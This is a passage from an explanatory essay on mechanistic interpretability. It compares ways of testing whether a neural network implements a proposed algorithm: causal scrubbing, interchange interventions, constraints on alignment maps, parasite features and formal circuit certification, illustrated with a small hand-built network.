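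The best argument for choosing a description by intervention is that interventions directly test the steps between input and output. When two algorithms compute the same function, only those steps can determine which one the network runs. If an algorithm's steps respond to interventions as the network's parts do, that gives a reason to think the network runs it that brevity alone does not. Such an algorithm is also more useful for repairing the network, because it predicts what an edit will do.

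### From outputs to inner steps

Some tests are much stricter than others. We can see what each one adds by comparing M with the simplest description of the hand-built network N, a table that lists the right answer for each of the sixteen inputs and has no inner steps.

The weakest test compares outputs. M, M* and the table all get sixteen out of sixteen.

A stricter test deletes everything outside a proposed circuit and checks whether the circuit still works. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns this idea into statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised there, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. When there are only two kinds of object, N doesn't need the last two units of its second hidden layer. Setting them to zero leaves Y = |p − q|, which is still zero exactly when the answer is yes.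 Deleting any of the other six hidden units causes errors. The test therefore finds a six-unit circuit, but it doesn't show what those units compute, because M and the table both fit the smaller network as well as they fitted N.

Interchange interventions on a single variable are the first test of an inner step. M predicts all 256 results for B1 and all 256 for B2. What the table predicts depends on how we read it. If we take it to mean that the hidden units make no difference once the inputs are fixed, then copying in the values of the first two units from another input should never change the answer, and the table is wrong for half of the pairs. We could more cautiously treat all the hidden units as the inside of one step. The table then makes no prediction about changes to them, so no interchange intervention can refute it. On that reading, we have a reason to prefer M only if we want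 a description to make more predictions, as well as correct ones.

An experimenter can also change several variables at once, taking each from a different source input. N allows 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 such interventions on B1 and B2 together, and M predicts all of them. These add little here, because single swaps already produce every combination of B1 and B2. They are more useful when a network has backup routes, as with the three-edge chain in GPT-2, where cutting the edges one at a time would have suggested that none of them mattered.

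### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a test that makes many swaps at once and gives a whole explanation a single score. Any explanation implies that certain changes shouldn't matter. For example, if B1 records only whether the shapes match, the network should work equally well when the B1 units take their values from any other input with matching shapes. The test of M as an explanation of N runs as follows.

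1. Pick a reference input, such as 0, 0, 1, 0. The shapes match and the faces differ, so the right answer is no.
2. Pick a random input whose shapes also match, and take the first two hidden units from it.
3. Separately, pick a random input whose faces also differ, and take the other two first-layer units from that one.
4. Run the rest of N on this mixture and compare the result with the right answer for the reference input.

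In a deeper network, the procedure works backwards from the output and repeats these replacements at every step. Any part that the explanation treats as irrelevant gets its value from a random input. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before.

N gives the right answer every time, so M and the table both get perfect scores. The table's only step uses the whole input, so the only permitted replacement for an input is that same input, and the test changes nothing. A high score means little unless we also know how specific the explanation is.

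The researchers' own results show the same effect. They studied a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. Their first claim was that three attention heads (parts that move information between positions) send the important information to the output. The second described how two of these heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of each kind, and the third described how the remaining head checks the nesting. They measured performance on a scale where 100% is the original model's loss and 0% is the loss with shuffled labels. The first two claims together recovered 88%, the first and third 84%, and all three 72%, so choosing the highest score would mean choosing a less complete explanation that omits the third claim.

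Causal scrubbing can still expose a bad explanation. The researchers also tested a standard account of *induction*, in which a model continues a phrase it has seen earlier in the text. In a two-layer model, the simple version recovered only 35% of the performance. Adding several more routes for information raised this to 86%.

The meaning of such a figure is less clear. One of the researchers later wrote that their biggest regret about the project was thinking they knew how to interpret the numbers. The researcher found it plausible that explanations with such scores were good enough for practical use, but also that they were close to useless.

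The test can also overrate an incomplete explanation. Suppose one part of a model follows a rule of thumb and another part suppresses the rule where it tends to fail. On inputs where the rule works, suppression only hurts performance, so an explanation that ignores it can seem complete. Redwood Research suggests letting an opponent add detail to the explanation wherever this changes the score most. That would reveal the omission, but it also pushes every explanation towards more detail.

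### Parts that a description leaves out

M has no variable for N's second hidden layer. A description can omit a part because the part is irrelevant, or because it lies between two steps and needs no separate mention. The second hidden layer is relevant, because if we replace the values of all four of its units with their values from another input, N gives the other input's answer. That answer agrees with M's prediction for only half of the 256 pairs.

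A test that overwrites everything left out will therefore reject M as we first matched it to N. The repair is easy: we can count the second hidden layer as part of the step that computes C. But the table can use the same repair for every hidden unit. The tests so far give these results:

| Test | Trials on N | M | One-step table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 16 | all right | all right |
| Outputs without the two spare units | 16 | all right | all right |
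| Swapping B1 or B2 | 512 | all right | no prediction |
| Swapping both together | 4,096 | all right | no prediction |
| Causal scrubbing | random sample | perfect score | perfect score, with nothing swapped |
| Overwriting parts left out | none remain | passes after the repair | passes after the repair |

None of these tests refutes the cautious version of the table. M is better only because it makes more predictions and they are correct.

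For explanations that do make claims about inner steps, testing the omitted parts can be very valuable. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) compared more than thirty ways of scoring explanations. They built ten simulated systems with known high-level explanations, including a gas of particles that follows a gas law, a population of predators and prey, a compiled transformer and a simulated MOS 6502 processor. They then altered the systems or the explanations to make faulty versions, and checked which scores could tell good explanations from bad ones.

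Scores based on intervention did best. Scores based only on outputs, such as MDL, were unreliable, and so were scores based on the information in the system's states. The researchers also designed six faults that either left ordinary behaviour unchanged or appeared only under particular interventions. IIA detected two of the six. It compares only final outputs, so it can miss an error in an intermediate variable.

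Their own measure, the *causal abstraction error*, also checks intermediate variables. In the notation used earlier, it is the average of

D(τ(Run(L, i)), Run(H, ω(i)))

over sampled interventions i, where D is the distance between the translated state of the system and the state that the explanation predicts. Some of the interventions overwrite the omitted parts with noise. The measure detected all six faults, but only four when the researchers left out the interventions on omitted parts. For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect a bad explanation reliably. Rare errors take longer to find: an explanation that fails on a fraction f of cases needs a number of trials proportional to 1/f.

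The study is good evidence that intervention tests can detect mistakes that other tests miss. However, the same researchers designed the measure and the six faults, and they supplied the correct translation from each system to its explanation. In a trained network, we also have to discover the translation. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived translation could pass.

### Where should the detail stop?

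If we score a description by how many interventions it predicts correctly, we can usually improve its score by adding detail. M treats N's first two hidden units as a pair, with equal values meaning that the shapes match. Suppose the shapes are 0 and 1, so the two units are also 0 and 1. We then replace only the first unit with its value from an input whose shapes are 1 and 0. Both units are now 1, so M predicts a match, but N still behaves as it does when the shapes differ.

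A finer description could use one variable for "the first shape is larger" and another for "the second shape is larger", with the shapes matching when neither is true. It would correctly predict this swap and everything that M predicts. We could then add the exact size of Y, then every other quantity in the network. The process ends with N's full list of weights, which predicts the result of every intervention perfectly.

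If we judge descriptions only by causal accuracy, the best one is always the network itself, which is what we set out to explain. Choosing by intervention therefore also needs a rule for when to stop adding detail, and matching the network's parts does not provide one.

One reply is to accept some error in return for a simpler description. Beckers and Halpern defined abstraction exactly in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), but they wanted to extend the definition to approximate cases because most real mappings between levels are only roughly correct. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern proposed judging a description by its largest error. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues instead let the analyst choose how to measure distance, how much weight to give each intervention, and how to combine the results into one number.

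The same description can look better or worse depending on how its errors are scored. In one example, a system adds whole numbers, while the approximate description rounds each number down to a multiple of ten before adding. For 17 + 25, the system gives 42, which rounds down to 40, but the description gives 10 + 20 = 30. If all last digits are equally likely, the description is right 55% of the time, its average error is 4.5 and its largest error is 10. IIA resembles the first of these scores, since it measures how often the final outputs agree.

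None of the three scores includes a threshold for how much error is too much. Finer descriptions still tend to score higher, so we have to decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity.

There can be a good reason to choose a less accurate description. Geiger and colleagues, in their paper on computational explanation, imagine a network that runs M almost perfectly but treats one particular pair of different objects as the same. We could add this exception to M and get an exact fit, but then we could no longer say that the network *mistakes* the pair for a match, because the new algorithm treats the pair that way too. To call it a mistake, we have to prefer M, even though it is less accurate. Geiger and colleagues suggest that this might be justified if the larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it. An intervention score for the network alone would not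 include this correction, because it happens outside the network.

Another reply is to choose the coarsest description that keeps every causal difference of interest. The philosopher Stephen Yablo gave the example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson target, saying it does so because the target is crimson is misleading, since it would have pecked at a scarlet one too. The stated cause should be *proportional* to the effect, with no irrelevant detail.

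This rule stops before the full network. If we care only about how changes to the inputs affect N's answer, the rule selects the table. If we also care about the effects of changing the result of each comparison, it selects M. If we care about the effects of changing single hidden units, it selects a finer description. The rule therefore requires a list of the differences that matter, which the network does not determine.

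The criterion is better justified when it compares descriptions with the same level of detail. Given simple interventions on fixed groups of units, description M then beats M* because it is right about the network N, not because it includes more detail.

### How much depends on the experimenter?

Even when we know which description to test, we have to choose how to intervene. One of N's two spare units holds a copy of p. Setting this unit to zero never changes an answer, but replacing its value with the value from another input changes the answer for 32 of the 256 pairs. This happens when the shapes match, the faces differ, and the replacement value wrongly indicates that the shapes differ too.

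Redwood Research recommends swapping a part's values rather than setting them to zero. When researchers say that a part doesn't matter, they usually mean that it carries no information relevant to the task. A swap removes the information about the current input while keeping the part's activations realistic, whereas the part may never take the value zero.

The difference can go the other way in a language model. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (November 2026), Ömer Tekin Yavuz asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, two-choice questions about capital cities. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and measured the answer margin, how far the model's score for the right answer exceeds its score for the wrong one. Setting these neurons to zero cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. On new questions, zeroing the selected neurons cut the margin by 24%.

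When Yavuz replaced these neurons' activations with values from other capital questions, the margin hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, with a typical deviation of 0.12 around values of about 2.5. The model needs the neurons to stay near their normal level, but there was no evidence that they carry information about any particular city, even though by the usual standards they would seem to be part of how the model identifies capitals. Zeroing tests whether a network can do without a part's usual activity, while swapping tests whether it uses information the part carries about the current input. A description of an algorithm normally claims that the network uses such information, so swapping seems the better default.

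Yavuz's second experiment used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (Scar). For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set them to their activations from the first step, which asks for the main character (Simba). This made the model prefer the first-step answer in 28 of 32 cases across three models. Random neurons never had this effect.

Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original margin was small and in 4 of the 13 where it was large, though Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and large margins after seeing some of the results.

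The neurons' effects mostly added up, so a subset could flip the answer whenever its total effect exceeded the margin. With a small margin, many subsets can do that even if all 12 neurons contribute to one mechanism, so these subsets need not correspond to rival algorithms. Still, the result shows that changing the answer by changing certain neurons is weak evidence that those neurons in particular are the mechanism. The study was also small, with models of up to 1.7 billion parameters and only 12 candidate neurons per question.

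*Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026) varies many more choices at once. Its author, Ajay Pravin Mahale, wanted to know whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion about a model if they had to document it under the EU's AI Act. The test case was GPT-2 on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Mahale varied seven choices:

- the objective used to find a circuit
- the way of disabling edges
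- the source of replacement activations
- the measure of the circuit's performance
- the threshold that sets its size
- the wording of the prompts
- the random seed

Every option came from published work. After one search objective failed to run, 15,840 combinations remained, and 7,561 of them produced a usable circuit. Fixed rules then summarised each circuit by whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers and how spread out it was. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different summaries 73.2% of the time. The most common summary placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges.

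Fixing the performance measure reduced the disagreement to 59.4%, while fixing any of the other six choices reduced it by about three percentage points or less. Although the performance measure most affected the conclusions, it accounted for less than 1% of the variation in circuit size. The way of disabling edges, combined with the source of replacement activations, accounted for 79%.

The headline figure exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the statements include the circuit's size, which depends heavily on the settings. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and only by which layers they emphasised, the disagreement fell to 27.1%. Random circuits compared in the same way disagreed 38.2% of the time, so the searches find some real structure. Many of the circuits were also very poor. About a third had only ten edges, and the smallest circuits got only about 51% of the test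 sentences right. A stricter accuracy requirement would have excluded them. But size doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because the layer statement still differed for 57% of pairs among circuits with 2,000 edges.

The study covers one model and one task, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Still, it shows that a good intervention score is hard to interpret without knowing the settings that produced it. Prescribing all seven choices could make analysts agree, but their agreement would be evidence about the network only if there were a reason for each choice. For example, there is a reason to swap activations when the claim is about the information they carry.

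## Limiting how network states may be translated into an algorithm's variables

Even if researchers agree on how to swap activations, they still have to decide which activations stand for which variable. In a trained network, they usually do this by training an alignment map to maximize interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

### A map that does the algorithm's work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit except that the map be invertible, interchange interventions can't rule anything out. Every algorithm for a task then fits every network that meets five assumptions:

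1. One could write the possible inputs in a list, even an endless one. This is true of text and of digital images.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that leads to it.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
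5. The network already gives the right answer on every input.

The two-pairs task shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a layer keeps all the information about the four objects, and we want to find the shape comparison there. The map first rewrites each state that a real input can produce as a new list of numbers, chosen so that each number alone identifies the whole input. This is possible because there are more real numbers than inputs on any list. We let one of the new numbers stand for the comparison. Since that number identifies the input, we can determine from it whether the shapes match.

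If the base input is four 0s and we swap in that one number from the source input 1, 0, 0, 0, we get a list that no real input produces, because one number identifies the source and the rest identify the base. From this list alone, we can work out that M's answer after the swap is no. We can also work out M*'s answer, which is yes because nothing in M* depends on the comparison.

To continue the run, we have to turn the mixed list back into activations. No real input produces this list, so we may map it to any activations that no real input uses. We pick activations from which the later layers output "no" to fit M, or "yes" to fit M*. The third assumption guarantees that both kinds exist. Small enough changes to these activations don't change the output, so there are enough of them to map each mixed list to different activations.

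The later layers then only output an answer that the map has already computed. Without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel, so the network's output is unchanged. This is why the proof needs the fifth assumption.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second assumption, if we ignore rounding. The hand-built network N does not satisfy it, because its first hidden layer is all zeros whether the inputs are four 0s or four 1s. No map can therefore extract a variable from that layer that records what the first shape was. When a network discards information, this rules out some algorithms whichever map we use.

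### Fitting algorithms to untrained networks

The theorem establishes that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map on the two-pairs task, which is known as hierarchical equality. Each object was a list of four numbers, and the three-layer network answered more than 99% of inputs correctly. The *identity map* left the units unchanged, and the researchers searched for the best group of units for each variable. The *linear map* rotated or reflected a layer's axes. The *non-linear map* was itself an invertible ten-layer neural network.

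The identity map generally did worst. With linear maps, M fitted the early layers well but the third much less well, which suggests that the comparisons become harder to extract deeper in the network. With non-linear maps, M fitted every layer almost perfectly, so a researcher using only those maps would have missed what the linear maps showed about where the network stores its comparisons.

One algorithm stores the first object unchanged and computes the answer from it in a single step. Its IIA stayed around 50% with all three kinds of map. Further experiments suggested that the network did retain the object, but that the map was too small to use it.

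The researchers then tried networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The most complex maps still reached an IIA above 80% for M.

Sutter and colleagues got an even starker result with language models. They used the Mary and John task, known as indirect object identification. The algorithm has one inner variable, which records the name that is repeated as the giver, and it answers with the other name. They fitted this algorithm to Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With non-linear maps, the IIA was near-perfect for randomly initialised models of every size. The algorithm could also be aligned with the fully trained 31M and 70M models, which never learn the task, though less accurately than with their untrained versions. These models break the fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover them. In practice the map can supply the missing ability, because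 it affects the output whenever there is a swap.

Results with simpler maps did depend on training. The 410M model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map gave near-perfect IIA at every stage, including before training, while maps of one or two layers reached it only later. Linear maps came close only at the end of training, and their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. So the complexity of the map needed for a good fit fell as the model learned. A high IIA is therefore some evidence about the network when the map is linear, but almost none when the map has eight layers. Even linear maps sometimes scored above the model's own accuracy, so they may also perform a little of the computation themselves.

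### Five ways to limit the map

The strictest limit allows no re-expression, so each variable must correspond to its own group of neurons. Neurons are at least real parts of the network, and functions such as ReLU act on each of them separately. Some neurons also have a clear meaning, such as those Andrej Karpathy found in a language model in 2015. But this limit would have hidden M in the trained two-pairs network.

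Most researchers instead allow linear maps because of the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that networks encode information in directions, or in subspaces spanned by several directions. A unit in the next layer computes a weighted sum, so it can read a position along a direction in one step, while most other encodings would take more steps. Geiger and colleagues list studies that found linearly encoded variables in tasks ranging from arithmetic and grammar to factual recall and game playing.

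A third approach allows any map but penalizes its complexity, measured for instance in bits. Researchers must then decide how much accuracy justifies how much complexity. Those who worked on probes debated the same trade-off without resolving it, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to resolve it for alignment maps.

Another idea is to require that a map work on inputs it was not trained on. The theorem's map needs complete knowledge of the network and the inputs, so it amounts to extreme overfitting. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, the IIA was low. However, their maps generalised to new sentences with familiar names, including in untrained networks. The strictness of this limit therefore depends on how much the test inputs differ from the training inputs.

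The last limit allows only variables that the network's later layers read. Geiger and colleagues use a related condition for when part of a system *represents* something: the part must carry the information, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent it. This condition matters even for our small example, because the linear limit does not settle the choice between M and M*.

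N's first two hidden units, a and b, affect the next layer only through their sum. Their difference, a − b, equals X1 − X2, which is zero exactly when the shapes match. We can rotate the axes so that the sum and the difference become separate coordinates, then match D1 with the difference and D2 with everything else in the layer. Swapping the difference never changes the answer, and swapping everything else always gives the source's answer, as M* predicts for D1 and D2 respectively. M* therefore gets an IIA of 1 on both variables.

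This rotation only turns one pair of axes through 45 degrees, so a penalty on the map's complexity would barely affect M*. It is a much simpler way to get a perfect fit than the contrived interventions we considered earlier. The neuron limit would rule it out, because any group of raw units in that layer that records whether the shapes match must include both a and b, and swapping both changes the answer.

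On this matching, M* is also true, since N has a direction that records the shape comparison and that nothing uses. M no longer contradicts M*, because B1 and D1 correspond to different things. But if we require the network to use every variable in a description, M passes and M* fails, because M* describes one of its own variables as unused. This gives us a reason, based on how N works, to prefer M.

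### What a tight limit misses

Linear maps are not enough for every network. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found a counterexample in 2024 when they trained small recurrent networks to repeat a sequence of symbols. As Geiger and colleagues describe it, the direction of a vector stored the symbol's identity, and its size stored the symbol's position in the sequence. If the same symbol occurs at two positions, both copies lie along the same line, so a linear map cannot give each position its own direction. A researcher who allowed only linear maps would wrongly conclude that the network did not store the sequence as separate symbols.

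It is less clear how common such codes are in large models. In 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with a non-linear code in a pre-trained large language model. Some apparent cases are compatible with the linear hypothesis. For example, language models represent the days of the week on a circle, but a circle fits in a flat two-dimensional subspace, and the hypothesis allows more than one dimension. Researchers also reported a non-linear code for the board in a model trained on the game Othello, but later work found a linear one.

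If we allow only linear maps, we may miss variables that the network uses, but if we allow enough non-linearity to find every possible variable, we also find variables in networks that have learned nothing. Sutter and colleagues' paper refers to this dilemma in its title and recommends deciding case by case, using linear maps where there is reason to expect a linear code.

### Linear maps can join unrelated features

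Linear maps can also make a network appear to use an algorithm that it does not use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) begins with a rule that English does not have, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". A competent language model has no reason to follow this rule. But suppose its activations contain one direction that distinguishes masculine from feminine subjects and another that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can join the two and make gender appear to control the verb.

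For a swap of one variable through a linear map, the new state is

base + [r · (source − base)] w,

where r is the direction from which the swap reads and w is the direction in which it writes. In a rotation, r and w have to be the same. In other linear maps they can differ, as long as r · w = 1. We can therefore read from the gender direction and write mainly to the verb direction. If the two directions are at right angles and have length 1, we set

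r = gender direction, w = gender direction + λ × verb direction.

The number λ controls how strongly a difference in gender affects the verb. It must be large enough that swapping between subjects of different genders always moves the state past the point where the verb changes, but small enough that swapping between two subjects of the same gender never does. The researchers prove that a suitable λ exists whenever the two genders are far enough apart compared with the variation within each, even if the network itself does not connect gender to the verb. They call the resulting variable a *parasite feature*.

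They also prove a version for rotations, under stricter conditions. In their experiments, rotations had some effect but could not reliably impose the false rule on Pythia-1B. Adding an invertible linear change to just two coordinates after the rotation made the rule work on held-out sentences.

Nobody would propose the gender rule as an explanation of a real model, so the researchers also looked at a plausible hypothesis. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the ones column to the tens. A published benchmark suggested that a language model might have a variable for this carry. Llama 3.1 8B answers over 99% of two-digit additions correctly, but rotations fail to find the variable. The slightly looser maps seem to find it, since the model answers 81 instead of 91 after a swap that removes the carry.

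Two further tests suggest that the carry variable is a parasite. In the first, removing the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This suggests that the model barely needs the subspace, although models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. The second test seems stronger. The researchers trained new maps that used the carry to change the answer by each amount from 1 to 9, and each map worked at least 96.6% of the time. Adding two-digit numbers never requires a carry worth 3 or 7. If the method finds those variables too, then finding one worth 10 is weak evidence that the model uses it. The model may still represent the carry in some other way.

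Requiring a map to generalise does not exclude parasite features, because they can also generalise to new vocabulary. In a third task, the researchers linked the topic of a sentence to its sentiment, so that swapping a food word for an entertainment word, or the reverse, changed whether the model judged the sentence positive or negative. The training and test sentences shared none of the relevant nouns or adjectives. On the test sentences, swaps between topics still made the intended label about 37 times more probable relative to the other label, on average.

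Their definition calls a feature parasitic if it joins two "causally independent" directions, but they say this independence is hard to define in a deep network. They can rely on knowledge of English for gender and verbs, but we need tests like those for the carry when the model might plausibly use the variable.

### Keeping variables in separate blocks

The theorem's map and the parasite features both combine information that the network may keep apart. This suggests limiting how much a map mixes information rather than how non-linear it is. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) works out what such a limit would have to allow.

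Suppose a representation's coordinates fall into blocks, each corresponding to one concept. We can recode each block in any invertible way, even a non-linear one, and then reorder the coordinates. Every causal abstraction built on those blocks survives if we keep track of which coordinates belong to which concept. Any other invertible change breaks at least one of these abstractions, though a particular one may survive by luck. For example, if a block has two bits and its concept is whether they differ, flipping both depending on a bit from another block mixes the blocks but doesn't change whether the two bits differ.

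The theorem excludes the recoding between M and M*. To turn M* into M, we replace D2 with a variable that is 1 when D1 and D2 are equal. Setting this new variable to 1 copies the current value of D1 into D2 instead of setting one block to a fixed value. If D1 and D2 are our blocks, M is therefore not a permissible redescription of M*. But if we start with B1 and B2 as the blocks, the theorem excludes M* instead. The theorem determines which changes are compatible with a given division into blocks, so we need some other reason to choose the division.

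In a small synthetic experiment, Zaghw and colleagues also transferred interventions on blocks between independently trained models and found that the effects stayed approximately the same. So when two researchers find the same blocks but different coordinates inside them, their descriptions differ only in notation.

### Can the data reveal the right variables?

*Causal representation learning* tries to recover the variables instead of assuming them. The field studies when we can recover hidden variables, such as the topic and sentiment of a text, from the data they produce through an unknown function. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes what this field offers interpretability. The field's central negative result is that unlabelled data cannot determine the hidden variables without further assumptions, because too many different sets of variables would produce the same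 data.

Positive results depend on extra structure, and usually on data in which the hidden variables have changed in several ways. One method, the sparse shift autoencoder, uses pairs of examples that differ in an unknown number of concepts. It can recover the concepts that vary, except for their order and scale, but it can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the pairs. Other methods recover whole blocks of coordinates. Independent subspace analysis, for instance, finds blocks that vary independently of one another, up to the harmless recodings that Zaghw and colleagues describe.

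If their assumptions hold, these results can justify a particular limit on maps, so we no longer have to pick the blocks by taste. Joshi and colleagues emphasise that what we can recover depends on what we can do to the system. For example, a magnetised iron filing looks and weighs the same as an ordinary one, but a magnet can reveal the difference.

Recovering a variable from a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses it. A method could correctly identify the subject's gender in a layer where gender has no effect on the verb, and a parasite feature exploits this kind of information. Recoverability can narrow down the candidate variables, but we still need interventions to tell which ones the network uses.

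### What is native to the network?

All these limits are meant to admit variables that are native to the network and exclude those introduced by the map. Definitions of "native" can easily become circular. For example, we might define native variables as the ones that linear maps find, because networks encode information linearly, but much of the evidence for linear encoding comes from experiments with linear maps. Sutter and colleagues raise this problem themselves. They felt inclined to favour the linear hypothesis because linear maps tracked the Pythia model's performance, but they could not turn that intuition into a formal argument.

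We can set the limit with control experiments, widening the class of maps until it starts to fit algorithms to untrained networks or nonsense algorithms to trained ones. Neither control assumes anything about how networks encode information. The eight-layer maps fail the first control, and the rotations with a small linear addition fail the second. Plain rotations do better on both, which is a good reason to use them by default. But the controls can only show that a class of maps is too loose, not which variables a stricter class has missed.

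A more direct approach is to check whether a swap leaves the network in a state that some real input produces. When we match B1 with N's first two units and swap them, the resulting hidden layer is the one produced by the input with the source's shapes and the base's faces. By contrast, the theorem's map is designed to send every mixed list to activations that no real input produces. The rotation that made M* fit N can also produce such activations. With four 0s as the base and 1, 0, 0, 0 as the source, swapping the difference sets a to 0.5 and b to −0.5, but a ReLU unit can't output a negative number.

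We could therefore call a variable native if later layers respond to it and changing it moves the network between states the network reaches on its own. This definition isn't circular, since we can check both conditions without first deciding which algorithm the network runs. To exclude parasite features, we should also require that the variable's ordinary changes already produce the response. The gender rule fails this requirement because changing "man" to "woman" in a real sentence does not make Pythia-1B predict a plural verb.

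The definition still leaves some choices open. In a large network, a swap rarely reproduces a real state exactly, so we have to decide how close the match must be. Later layers may respond slightly to almost any direction, so we also have to decide how strong a response must be to count. And if two variables always change together on the inputs we test, changing one without the other produces a state that none of those inputs produces, even if the network computes the two separately. Whether a variable counts as native can therefore depend on which inputs we include.

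## Choosing the description that holds across inputs

Every test so far has used a chosen set of inputs, and the choice can hide a mistake. Suppose we study the hand-built network N only on the 8 of its 16 inputs where the two shapes match. On those eight, N answers yes exactly when the faces match, so the rule "compare the faces and ignore the shapes" fits N as well as M does.

Interchange interventions don't distinguish the two descriptions if we take both the base and the source from those eight inputs. N's first two hidden units are zero on all eight, so swapping their values changes nothing. Swapping the next two units makes N give the answer for the source's faces. Both descriptions predict these results for all 64 base–source pairs.

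On the other eight inputs the shapes differ, and the two descriptions always give opposite answers. N gives M's answer every time, so any one of these inputs is enough to reject the faces-only rule. This suggests breaking ties among descriptions that fit the inputs we have tested by choosing the one that still fits when the inputs change.

### Why one set of inputs is rarely enough

Geiger and colleagues make the strongest case for this criterion. They accept that a causal abstraction would give us almost everything we could ask for if we only wanted to explain one exact input–output mapping, in one system at one time. But we almost always want to use a small sample of a system's behaviour to work out what it will do beyond that sample, perhaps after more training. Tasks such as summarising a text are also open-ended, so nobody can list all the cases a description should cover.

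They imagine a child who succeeds at the two-pairs task with shapes and faces and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child runs M, we should expect success with shapes and arrows too, because the child only has to feed the arrows into the same comparison. If the child fails, we should conclude that the variable B2 stood at best for sameness of faces, not sameness in general.

M carries over to new objects only if they produce the right value of a variable that the system already uses. There is little reason to expect this if a contrived alignment map created the variable. Success on new inputs is therefore evidence that the system itself uses the description's variables.

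The argument also gives a reason to prefer M to M*, even though they agree on all sixteen original inputs. Suppose we show a network a new pair of arrows next to two matching shapes, and it outputs no. According to M, the network has computed that the arrows differ, so it should output yes when the same arrows appear next to two shapes that differ. M* doesn't imply this, because D2 takes all four objects at once and its value for one combination doesn't determine its value for another. If we added that D2 compares each pair first, M* would contain M's steps.

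### Stable under what?

A description can be stable in several ways, and success in one doesn't guarantee success in another.

The mildest change to the inputs is noise. N's six-unit circuit outputs |p − q|, where p and q are the sizes of the two differences. Suppose the shapes are 0 and 1, and the faces are 0 and 0.999 instead of 0 and 1. The circuit now outputs 0.001, which means no, while the full network still outputs 0, which means yes. M also predicts yes, so the algorithm still matches the network on this input, although the circuit doesn't.

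New inputs of the same kind, such as sentences like the one about Mary and John but with different names, test whether a description fits only the examples it was based on. Testing a different kind of input, such as the arrows, shows whether the network applies the same procedure to unfamiliar material.

Further training is harder to predict. If we retrained N to treat two particular shapes as matching, one change to the shape comparison should be enough, judging by M. But training might instead adjust later weights to suit the particular combinations in the new examples. Geiger and colleagues conclude that making such predictions requires knowing how the system learns as well as which algorithm it implements.

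### What a proof over a range of inputs certifies

For noise, researchers can replace sampling with proof. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, choose a set of inputs and a small region around each one. They then certify that, for every input z in those regions,

‖circuit(z) − network(z)‖ ≤ δ.

Here δ is a tolerance that the researcher sets, and everything outside the circuit stays at fixed values. To obtain the proof, they feed the same input to the network and a copy of the circuit, and use a verification program to check whether any input in the region could make the two outputs differ by more than δ. The program calculates bounds on the outputs, so it can cover infinitely many inputs at once. A second guarantee applies when the circuit's inputs are fixed and the rest of the network can take any values that inputs from a region would produce.

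On four small vision networks, circuits that passed ordinary sampling tests stayed within the tolerance over the whole region only 9.5% to 46.5% of the time. The certified circuits always did, and they were only slightly larger. For the network that reads handwritten digits, they averaged 15.8 neurons, compared with 12.6 for the circuits tested by sampling. The main drawback was that certification was slow. It took about ten minutes per circuit for that network and about fifty for one that classifies colour photographs, while sampling took less than a second.

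The certificate covers the circuit's output but not what its parts compute, and it doesn't rule out rival circuits. In a toy example from the same paper, six parts together always output the second of two input bits. One part does this alone, and so does a pair of other parts. Both circuits match the full network on every possible input, so extending the range of inputs could not distinguish them.

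### Predicting when a language model will be right

Nobody can yet give such proofs for large language models, but researchers can test descriptions on unfamiliar inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks:

- the Mary and John task
- judging whether a price lies between two bounds
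- recalling facts
- multiple-choice exam questions
- following an instruction

For each task, they took an algorithm from earlier research and used rotations to locate its variables. They then changed the inputs in ways that shouldn't matter to the algorithm, such as replacing a dollar sign with a lira sign, and tried to predict which of the model's answers would be right.

Their best method, *counterfactual simulation*, checks whether the model has computed a variable properly on a new question. They take the variable's value from that run and insert it into runs on questions the model answers correctly. If the outputs match the algorithm's predictions, they count the model's answer to the new question as probably right.

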